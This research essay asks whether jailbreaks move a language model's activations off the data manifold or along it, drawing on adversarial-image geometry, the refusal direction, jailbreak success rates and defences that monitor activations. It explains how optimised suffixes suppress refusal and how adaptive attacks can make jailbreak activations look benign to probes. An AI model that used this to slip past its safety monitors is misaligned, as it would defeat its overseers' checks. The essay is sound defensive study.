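# Whether jailbreaks push activations off the data manifold or along it

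## Jailbreaks, activations and the manifold hypothesis

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of the text at each layer. These lists, called activations, determine what it writes next. Ordinary text produces activations that fill only a small part of the space of possible values. A jailbreak might move activations out of that part, into regions that ordinary text never reaches, or it might leave them in ordinary regions where the model fails to refuse. Researchers have long debated the same two possibilities for images altered to fool image classifiers.

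The answer matters to anyone who defends a model by monitoring its activations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, among the ways to detect misuse, and cites their speed and low cost as advantages. Other methods start by modelling normal activations. *N-GLARE* (2025), a method for evaluating safety, fits a mean and a covariance to activations from benign prompts, uses the main directions of variation as a flat approximation of the "benign manifold", and measures how other activations turn away from it. If a jailbreak produces activations like those of a request for a soup recipe, a defence based on distance from normal cannot block it without blocking the recipe request too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports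 that when attackers take the defence into account, the activations of jailbreaks and benign prompts become effectively inseparable at any single layer.

### Adversarial examples and the shape of data

The argument began with images, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. An input deliberately altered in a small way to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the colour values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with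 adversarial examples*, 2017).

Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the panda example's $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changes the sum by roughly a thousand times the average weight.

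This is only one of several explanations, and the field has not settled on any of them. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists it alongside explanations based on the geometry of decision boundaries, the network's reliance on fragile but predictive features, or the departure of adversarial examples from the data manifold. The last of these rests on the manifold hypothesis, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) states as the idea that high-dimensional data often lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. A manifold is a smooth and possibly curved surface with any number of dimensions; a bent sheet of paper is a two-dimensional one in three-dimensional space. Picking pixel values at random almost always produces static rather than a photograph, because photographs occupy a very thin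 part of the space of possible images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 150,528 values each, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43. Language models may have a similar structure inside them. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates a dimension of about 20 to 25 for the paths that a model's internal states trace during reasoning.

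At any point on a manifold there are two ways to move. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives the standard definitions. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a smooth manifold of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$, and let $x$ be a point on it. The tangent space at $x$ contains the directions in which one can set off from $x$ while staying, for the first instant, within $\mathcal{M}$. It has $d$ dimensions. The normal space contains every direction at right angles to all of those, and has the remaining $D - d$. Any small change $\delta$ therefore splits in exactly one way into two parts,

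$$\delta = \delta_{\text{tangent}} + \delta_{\text{normal}}.$$

A tangent change to the panda photograph gives another believable photograph, perhaps with the head slightly turned or the light a little lower. A normal change, such as adding a faint layer of structured noise, gives an image no camera would produce. If the estimate for ImageNet is right, each photograph has at most 43 tangent directions and more than 150,000 normal ones. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that this surplus of normal directions is a key reason adversarial examples are so common.

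There is also reason to expect trouble especially in the normal directions, because training data lie on or near the manifold and constrain a network's behavior much less elsewhere. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues that a function can be zero everywhere on the manifold and still have almost any slope in the normal directions. Adding such a function to a classifier leaves its output on every natural image unchanged but completely changes its response to a small step off the manifold. The theorem only proves that such a network can exist. The 2026 paper notes that the network's capacity and training process limit what happens off the manifold in practice, and its experiments find that the normal part of a trained network's response is highly informative.

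Experiments with images have found adversarial examples both off the data manifold and on it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe adversarial changes roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, also built adversarial examples that stay on the manifold.

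### From a prompt to activations

To carry the question over to jailbreaks one needs to know where a language model's activations come from. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

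$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

The running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, the vector at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. Chat models place a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where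 the reply should begin, and researchers who study refusal usually take their measurements at or near these tokens.

A user who can only type prompts chooses the tokens, and the model computes the activations from them. Someone with access to the weights can also add a vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called activation steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, no prompt reproduces the steered activations, with probability one. Jailbreaking a model by steering therefore does not show that a prompt can jailbreak it.

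### Safety training and the refusal direction

Models learn to refuse mostly in the training that follows their initial training on text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two main kinds of data that developers use for this. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a good refusal for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a harmful and a harmless response to the same request, and training makes the harmless one more likely. Developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would be useless. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, adds more recent methods, including training on attacks and training the model to reason about safety before it answers. All of this data is finite, and DeepMind's researchers cite evidence that its effect can be shallow. In one analysis, most of the change was in the first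 few tokens of the response.

Arditi and colleagues looked for the trace of this training inside 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They did this at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens after the instruction, then used a separate set of instructions to choose the single vector that controlled refusal best. This vector is the refusal direction, $r$. When they erased the component along $r$ from every activation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests gave unsafe answers instead. When they added $r$ to the activations on harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga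 can be dangerous.

So the direction has a causal effect on refusal, at least in these models. What it represents is less clear, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might be something like "harm" or "danger". Later work has also complicated the claim that there is only one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes two such results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, which means a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The single direction is best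 treated as a convenient axis for measurement, and most work on jailbreaks and activations uses it or something close to it.

### Two kinds of jailbreak and how to score them

An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. The resulting prompt usually looks like an ordinary question followed by a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. A reworded jailbreak is fluent throughout and changes the framing, style, tense or language of the request, for instance by putting the question in Italian or asking for the answer as an encyclopedia article.

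Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak, with both kinds among them, on 352 harmful requests and four chat models. They scored each type by its attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have drawn out the harmful behaviour:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n_{\text{total}}}.$$

The success rate depends on the model as much as on the attack. Suffixes optimised for each request succeeded 86% of the time on Vicuna 13B but 13% of the time on MPT 7B, where the researchers lacked the computing power to search for better ones. A jailbreak that wrapped the request in poetry exercises succeeded 33% of the time on Vicuna and 63% on MPT. The rate also depends on how success is judged. Ball and colleagues used two other language models to judge the responses, which gave one jailbreak a success rate of 85% on Qwen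 14B. When the researchers read the responses, they found that Qwen had often just repeated the question.

A gibberish jailbreak can produce activations that look normal, at least along the refusal direction, so we can't assume that gibberish pushes activations off the manifold while fluent prose keeps them on it. Arditi and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen 1.8B, 128 harmful instructions in three versions: plain, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. With the random suffix, the activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction. The optimised suffix reduced the alignment until it closely resembled that of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This result covers only one optimised suffix on one model. Ball and colleagues tested many more types of jailbreak.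 In most of their models, effective jailbreaks, both gibberish and fluent, lowered the activations' alignment with a similar direction for harmfulness, but the size of the drop did not track success. For example, one role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B with a rather small drop.

Measuring an activation along one direction gives one coordinate and leaves hundreds or thousands unknown. An activation whose value on the refusal axis is typical of harmless prompts may lie among those prompts' activations, or far from them in a direction nobody measured.

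### Adaptive attacks and the two pictures

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence that the attacker knows about. OpenAI reported in 2017 that every defence against adversarial images its researchers had tested failed against such attacks, because each blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for anyone who knew how it worked. For this reason, DeepMind's researchers suggest giving testers full knowledge of a system's safeguards. They also note that after a decade and more than 9,000 papers, adversarial images are still easy to find for anyone with full access to a classifier.

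If attackers can adapt to a defence that monitors activations, evaluating it requires knowing whether any prompt can obtain the harmful answer while keeping the activations normal, and whether an attacker could find one with reasonable effort. Showing that the jailbreaks in today's collections produce unusual activations is not enough, because nobody selected them to produce normal ones.

According to the off-manifold explanation, a jailbreak works by pushing activations out of the region that natural text occupies and into regions where safety training had no examples, so there is little reason to expect the model to refuse. The resulting activations should be measurably far from normal ones, and a defender could detect or undo the shift.

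If jailbreaks push activations along the manifold, they move them within the region that natural text occupies, to a part where the model answers instead of refusing. The activations would then be normal, and the defender would have to correct what the model does in that part of the region.

Both pictures could be true of different jailbreaks, or of the same jailbreak at different layers.

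## Whether adversarial images leave the data manifold

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial images were extremely rare. As Stutz and colleagues describe this view, small pockets of error lie among the correct answers, and an ordinary test image almost never lands in one. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values per image. For each of 100 photographs, they found the shortest change that altered the classifier's answer, then the shortest change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to an error grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and random mixtures of the 50 directions usually reached a nearby error too. The errors near a photograph therefore form a large continuous region,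 not isolated pockets.

The number of directions also suggests that this region extends off the data manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions. If that is right, 50 mutually orthogonal directions cannot all run along the manifold, and on average at least 60% of their squared length must point off it.

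### Boundary tilting and a linear example

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin gave a geometric explanation of adversarial images called boundary tilting. A classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, can separate the training data correctly and still tilt so far that it passes close to all of the data. Shamir and colleagues point out that the mathematical analysis covered only linear classifiers, but a linear classifier is enough to show the effect.

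Suppose each input has 100 coordinates and natural data vary only in the first two. The other 98 are always zero, so the data manifold is a plane. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with a weight of 1 on the first, 0 on the second and 0.5 on each of the rest, and its answer changes when the sum falls below a threshold. Take an input that is above the threshold by 1. If an attacker may use only some of the coordinates, the shortest change that reaches the threshold has a length of 1 divided by the length of the weight vector on those coordinates:

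$$\text{on the manifold: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0^2}} = 1, \qquad \text{unconstrained: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0^2+98\times 0.5^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{25.5}} \approx 0.198.$$

The unconstrained change is about a fifth as long. It is proportional to the weights, so 24.5/25.5, or 96%, of its squared length is off the manifold. An attacker who moves only in directions off the manifold needs a change of length 0.202, which is only 2% longer than the unconstrained one.

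Each of the 98 off-manifold coordinates matters less than the first coordinate, but their effects add up. Ordinary gradient training leaves their weights at their starting values, because it corrects each weight in proportion to the value of its coordinate, and these coordinates are zero in every example. The resulting boundary meets the data plane at an angle of only 11 degrees. If the 98 weights were zero, the boundary would be perpendicular to the plane, and the shortest change would have length 1 whether or not it had to stay on the manifold. Anders and colleagues prove in *How to track your tangent space* that smooth functions on curved manifolds can have the same freedom off the manifold.

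### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues extend this idea to deep networks. They propose that training has two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold and stays there. In the second, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to learn than deep ones, and they are enough if the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold.

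If this model is right, a cat photograph lies just above or below a region of images that the network labels as guacamole, though they look nothing like it. An attacker reaches that region by moving at right angles to the manifold, which would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise rather than like the target class. Shamir and colleagues trained small networks on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three, where they could watch the boundary cling to the data and then dimple. They could not see the boundary of a network trained on CIFAR-10, but its average distance from the test images fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts.

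To test the model on real images, they estimated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. They nudged each entry of the code to find the directions in which the reconstruction could move. They then attacked classifiers with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. One version of the attack was unconstrained, one removed the off-manifold part of every step, and one removed the on-manifold part. They used MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last two rows of the table follow from the angles they measured between the unconstrained attack and the manifold.

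| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unconstrained | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Length of off-manifold attack, relative to unconstrained | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| On-manifold share of the unconstrained attack's squared length | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| The same share for a random change | 2% | 4% | 2% |

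The linear example gives almost the same pattern, with relative lengths of 5.05 and 1.02. The two attacks also looked different. The on-manifold attack shortened and recoloured an aeroplane's wings to turn it into a bird, while the off-manifold attack added faint noise around the plane. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were too small to alter an image visibly, because they had to spread over so many pixels.

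These results show that the shortest attacks leave the estimated manifold, but they are weaker evidence for dimples. A random change also points almost entirely off a low-dimensional manifold, because nearly all the available directions do. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attack pointed along the manifold more than a random change would. The number of directions also affects how long an attack must be. If a network were equally sensitive in all $n$ directions, an attack confined to $k$ of them would have to be about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as an unrestricted one, which comes to 7 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. The on-manifold attack needed to be longer than that only on CIFAR-10. In the other two cases, the number of off-manifold directions seems enough to explain the difference in length, without the extra steepness that the dimpled manifold model predicts.

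Salvatore and colleagues measured the number of directions from the network's side. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it saw, say, a cat. Then they counted the directions in which the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one line and equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10. The region that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore extends far beyond photographs of cats in nearly every direction, and most of the images in it look like static.

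A region that fills so much of the space is close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have smaller regions, and found this pattern across 18 networks. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio was down to about 250, and a few of the generated images were recognisable as horses or dogs. This is a correlation, and the training that made those networks robust might have shrunk the regions as a side effect. The correlation is still hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images are mainly an on-manifold problem.

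### Errors on the manifold

The other side of the dispute begins with an artificial problem in which researchers know the manifold exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

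Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, returning the point to its own sphere after each step, so every point they reached was a legitimate example of its class. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that no choice of network can avoid this as long as some errors remain. If a classifier labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

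$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them into a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, however, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches nearly that far. In 500 dimensions, 99% accuracy allows an average distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million allows only 0.23.

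Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler network, whose boundary they could write down exactly, and it showed how such rare errors can arise. The boundary was an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it separated the spheres perfectly only if every coefficient was in the right range. After the network was trained on a million points, most coefficients were outside that range, yet its estimated error rate was less than one in ten billion. The mistakes in the coefficients cancelled out on typical points, but an attacker could look for points where they did not. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

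Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, which leaves one normal direction, whereas a photograph has very few tangent directions and many normal ones. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may have more structure than a uniform sphere. The sphere experiment does prove that a model with a tiny error rate on natural data can still make errors close to natural inputs.

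Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made a stronger claim about real images, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In one experiment, they ordered the principal directions of each CIFAR-10 class by how much the training images varied along them. They treated the first 500 as on-manifold and the last 500 as off-manifold, and gave attacks in both sets the same limit on length. Attacks cut a standard classifier's accuracy to 12% along the first 500 directions, 22% along the last 500, and 5.27% when they could use all 3,072.

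This result is compatible with that of Shamir and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of on-manifold and off-manifold directions, while Shamir and colleagues compared the manifold with everything outside it. The linear classifier above produces both results. The shortest successful change has length 1 on the two coordinates in which the data vary and 1.41 on any two of the others, so if each attack can use two directions and a change of length at most 1.2, only the on-manifold attack succeeds. An attack that can use all 98 off-manifold coordinates needs a change of length only 0.202. Natural images can vary most in the directions to which a network is most sensitive, even though the shortest attack lies almost entirely in the other directions.

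In the second experiment, the attacker used a generative model, a network that produces realistic images from a short code. The attacker changes the code instead of the pixels, so the result stays close to the natural images the model has learned to produce. The table gives accuracy under the strongest version of each attack for classifiers with standard training and those trained on one of the two kinds of attack.

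| Data and training | Attack on pixels | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, trained on pixel attacks | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, trained on code attacks | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel attacks | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on code attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, trained on pixel attacks | 38.9% | 7.2% |
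| ImageNet, trained on code attacks | 0.0% | 27.5% |

On standard classifiers, the code attack did better than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. It also had an advantage, because a small change in the code can change the image's pixels a lot. So the table does not establish that on-manifold attacks are stronger in general. It does clearly show that training against one kind of attack gives little protection against the other. Classifiers trained on pixel attacks resisted those attacks far better than standard classifiers did, but still failed on most images when the attacker changed the code.

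Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. In this model, the most damaging small changes go in the directions where the data vary least, which is consistent with the off-manifold view. Ordinary adversarial training therefore mainly protects against changes in those directions and does little to reduce on-manifold errors.

### Two kinds of error

Stutz and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by distinguishing ordinary attacks, which may change pixels freely, from attacks that must stay on the manifold. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so they could compute the nearest legitimate image to any adversarial one. Almost every time, it was the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Almost any small change would do so, because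 the transformations have only six degrees of freedom and the images have 784 pixels. The result still matters to a defender, because it means an ordinary attack on these letters produces an image that the data source could not have produced.

For attacks on the manifold they had to be more careful about what counts as an error. A large enough change along the manifold can turn a 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is right. By their definition, a changed image $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier's answer differs from the original label $y$ while $y$ is still the most probable label under the true distribution:

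$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y.$$

On-manifold adversarial examples exist, although Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. They trained classifiers on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on unfamiliar test images, and that vulnerability to ordinary attacks is a largely separate problem.

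The evidence for this is best on the letters and handwritten characters, and weaker on pictures of clothing, where the generative models were less accurate. If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, training on them should also improve accuracy on normal images. It did so on the letters, but Xiao and colleagues got mixed results. Training on code attacks raised accuracy on normal ImageNet images from 74.7% to 78.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%. The term "generalisation error" can also mislead, because the spheres network made such errors even though none appeared in a test on 20 million points.

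In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) asked how many on-manifold errors remain when a classifier has almost unlimited data. Each image showed a single curve, and the task was to decide whether it crossed itself. They could compute the correct answer for any curve, so they did not have to assume that a small change left the label the same. A network trained on 66 million images reached 98.75% accuracy. A barely visible attack on the pixels reduced this to 12.86%. When they attacked the numbers that generate the curve, using nine sizes of change across a 256-fold range, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

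Pixel attacks worked on almost any image, even one with a large and obvious loop, but the remaining on-manifold errors tended to be close to the true boundary, on curves where a person would also struggle to see whether the lines crossed. Kindermans and Staats then trained a second network on images with random noise added to every pixel, which in effect thickens the manifold enough to include the small pixel attacks. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%.

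This is the clearest evidence that leaving the manifold causes most ordinary adversarial errors, at least on this task. The result may not carry over fully to photographs, because no photograph collection has 66 million images with perfect labels, and earlier work had found noise training much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robustness also becomes harder to achieve as images grow. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height, accuracy under an attack of equal strength per pixel was 88.5%.

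### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) reports an experiment that complicates the idea that off-manifold directions are meaningless. In a simplified version described by Shamir and colleagues, the researchers train a classifier on photographs of cats and guacamole. They then alter each cat photograph slightly until the classifier labels it "guacamole", and each guacamole photograph until the classifier labels it "cat". Next, they train a new network on only the altered photographs and these wrong labels, so every photograph that looks like a cat to a person is labeled "guacamole". The new network still correctly classifies many ordinary cat photographs.

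Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the adversarial changes contain features that help predict the class of natural images but that people do not notice. Shamir and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which the altered photographs form a slightly shifted manifold, and training the second network on it recreates nearly the same boundary. They associate the unnoticed features with off-manifold directions and say the two explanations need not conflict.

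The linear example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the 98 minor coordinates are not quite constant, and each is higher by 0.02 in one class than in the other. This difference is too small to notice in any single coordinate, but with weights of 0.5, the 98 differences together shift the classifier's sum by 0.98. That is nearly the whole margin, so these coordinates are useful for classification. A change that imitates this difference has a length of 0.198. Whether it leaves the manifold depends on whether a variation of 0.02 counts as part of the manifold or as noise around it.

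### How the estimate and the size limit affect the result

Nobody knows the true manifold for photographs, and the estimates are rough. Shamir and colleagues report that the average distance between an image and its reconstruction by the autoencoder was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The unconstrained attacks moved the images by about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15, so on ImageNet the average reconstruction distance was roughly 260 times the length of the attack. The researchers used only the directions of the estimated manifold, which can be roughly right even when its position is wrong. Still, if an autoencoder loses fine texture, every change in fine texture will count as off-manifold.

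An estimate with too many dimensions has the opposite effect. If a researcher studying the linear classifier mistakenly included ten of the 98 unused coordinates, the shortest "on-manifold" change would fall from 1 to 0.53, and attacks on the manifold would look nearly twice as efficient as they are. This may be happening in the experiments on real images. Xiao and colleagues used 500 principal directions, but Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a class varies in only about 20 dimensions. Principal directions are also straight, so moving an image along one can take it off a curved manifold. Stutz and colleagues used generative models, which can produce images that no camera would, and they acknowledge that some of their on-manifold examples are not strictly on the true manifold.

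The size limit matters just as much. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker can defeat the linear classifier only by leaving the manifold, but with a limit of 1, attacks that stay on it also work. Success rates measured at the larger limit would therefore show no difference between the two kinds of attack. Limits on code and limits on pixels are in different units, so setting both to the same number does not make the comparison fair. Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem by trying many sizes and recomputing the true label every time.

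The way a change's size is measured can also favour either on-manifold or off-manifold attacks. In *OMG-ATTACK*, Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) trained a network to produce adversarial images that a second network, the discriminator, could not distinguish from real ones. When they limited the change to each pixel, training never succeeded, because the discriminator could always spot the altered images. Training worked when they limited the total change instead, which let the attack concentrate on a few important places. Many standard robustness tests use the per-pixel limit, which suits faint noise across the whole image better than a concentrated change such as a shortened wing.

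### The dispute in 2026

In recent work, researchers accept that both kinds of adversarial image exist, but disagree about which kind matters for a given purpose. On-manifold attacks have an advantage in transfer. An attack transfers if it also fools networks that the attacker could not inspect. Shamir and colleagues called transfer the main problem that their model leaves open. Bar Tal and colleagues found that images kept close to the manifold were about as effective as leading methods against the network they had trained on, and significantly more effective against other networks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues for removing the off-manifold part of an attack because that part exploits quirks of one network that others do not share. Its method suppresses that part with simple operations such as resizing the image. An attacker with full access to a network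 would have little reason to do this, since the easiest attacks leave the manifold.

Defenders have also begun to treat on-manifold robustness as a separate goal. A common way to guarantee robustness is to classify many noisy copies of an image and take the most frequent answer. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) shapes the noise to match the variation among similar images, making it large where natural images differ and nearly zero elsewhere. This is meant to guarantee robustness to meaningful changes, which ordinary noise covers poorly.

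Measurements inside networks now also support the off-manifold view. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined models that represent images and text in a shared space. It found that representations of adversarial images lie more in directions that clean images rarely use, so they can be detected by their distance from clean examples. Its proof assumes that clean representations lie near the manifold and that adversarial ones deviate from it, so it does not rule out attacks that stay close. Defences that pull an image back to a learned manifold before classifying it have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which Kindermans and Staats attribute to the difficulty of learning the manifold well enough.

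## What on and off the manifold mean for a language model's activations

An altered photograph is off the data manifold if no camera would produce it. Activations have no test this simple, because "the manifold" can mean at least three different sets, and a jailbreak's activations can be inside one and outside another.

The reachable set contains every activation that some sequence of tokens can produce in a given model. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary, $K$ is the length of the longest prompt it accepts, and $x^{(l)}(s)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $s$, then

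$$R^{(l)} = \{\, x^{(l)}(s) : s \in \mathcal{V}^{\leq K} \,\}.$$

Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at any position equals the last activation of the prompt cut off at that point. The definition therefore covers every position. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defined a similar set for outputs, containing everything that a prompt, sensible or meaningless, can make the model write next when placed before a given text. Adding at most ten tokens could make the real next token of a Wikipedia passage the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. Sometimes four tokens were enough to make one of the tokens the model had rated least likely its top choice, so a short prompt can produce even an output that is very improbable after ordinary text.

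The typical region is the part of activation space where activations from natural text are common, defined as all points where their density $p(x)$ is above some threshold. This definition requires choosing the natural text, the layer, the token positions and the threshold, and different choices can change whether a given jailbreak counts as leaving the region. The region is thin whatever the choices. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) estimates the dimension of last-token activations on a sample of 50,000 Wikipedia sequences. In every model, the estimate was orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which was always over 3,500.

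The safety-trained region is the part of activation space covered by the examples on which the model learned to refuse. If we defined it by the model's behaviour, as the region where the model refuses correctly, every successful jailbreak would lie outside it by definition, so being outside the region could not explain why a jailbreak worked.

None of these sets contains another. The reachable set consists of separate points, while the typical region also includes the space between them. A random string of tokens produces a reachable activation that may be far from typical. Training a model to refuse gibberish attacks extends the safety-trained region to activations that natural text may never produce.

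The activations produced by a text jailbreak are in the reachable set by definition, so "off the manifold" can't mean unreachable. They may still lie outside the typical region, the safety-trained region, or both.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* by treating the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. In a standard transformer this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights land on it with probability zero. For any two different prompts, some weights give different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. They also prove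 that this remains true after training by gradient descent. When they compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, they found no pair with the same activation.

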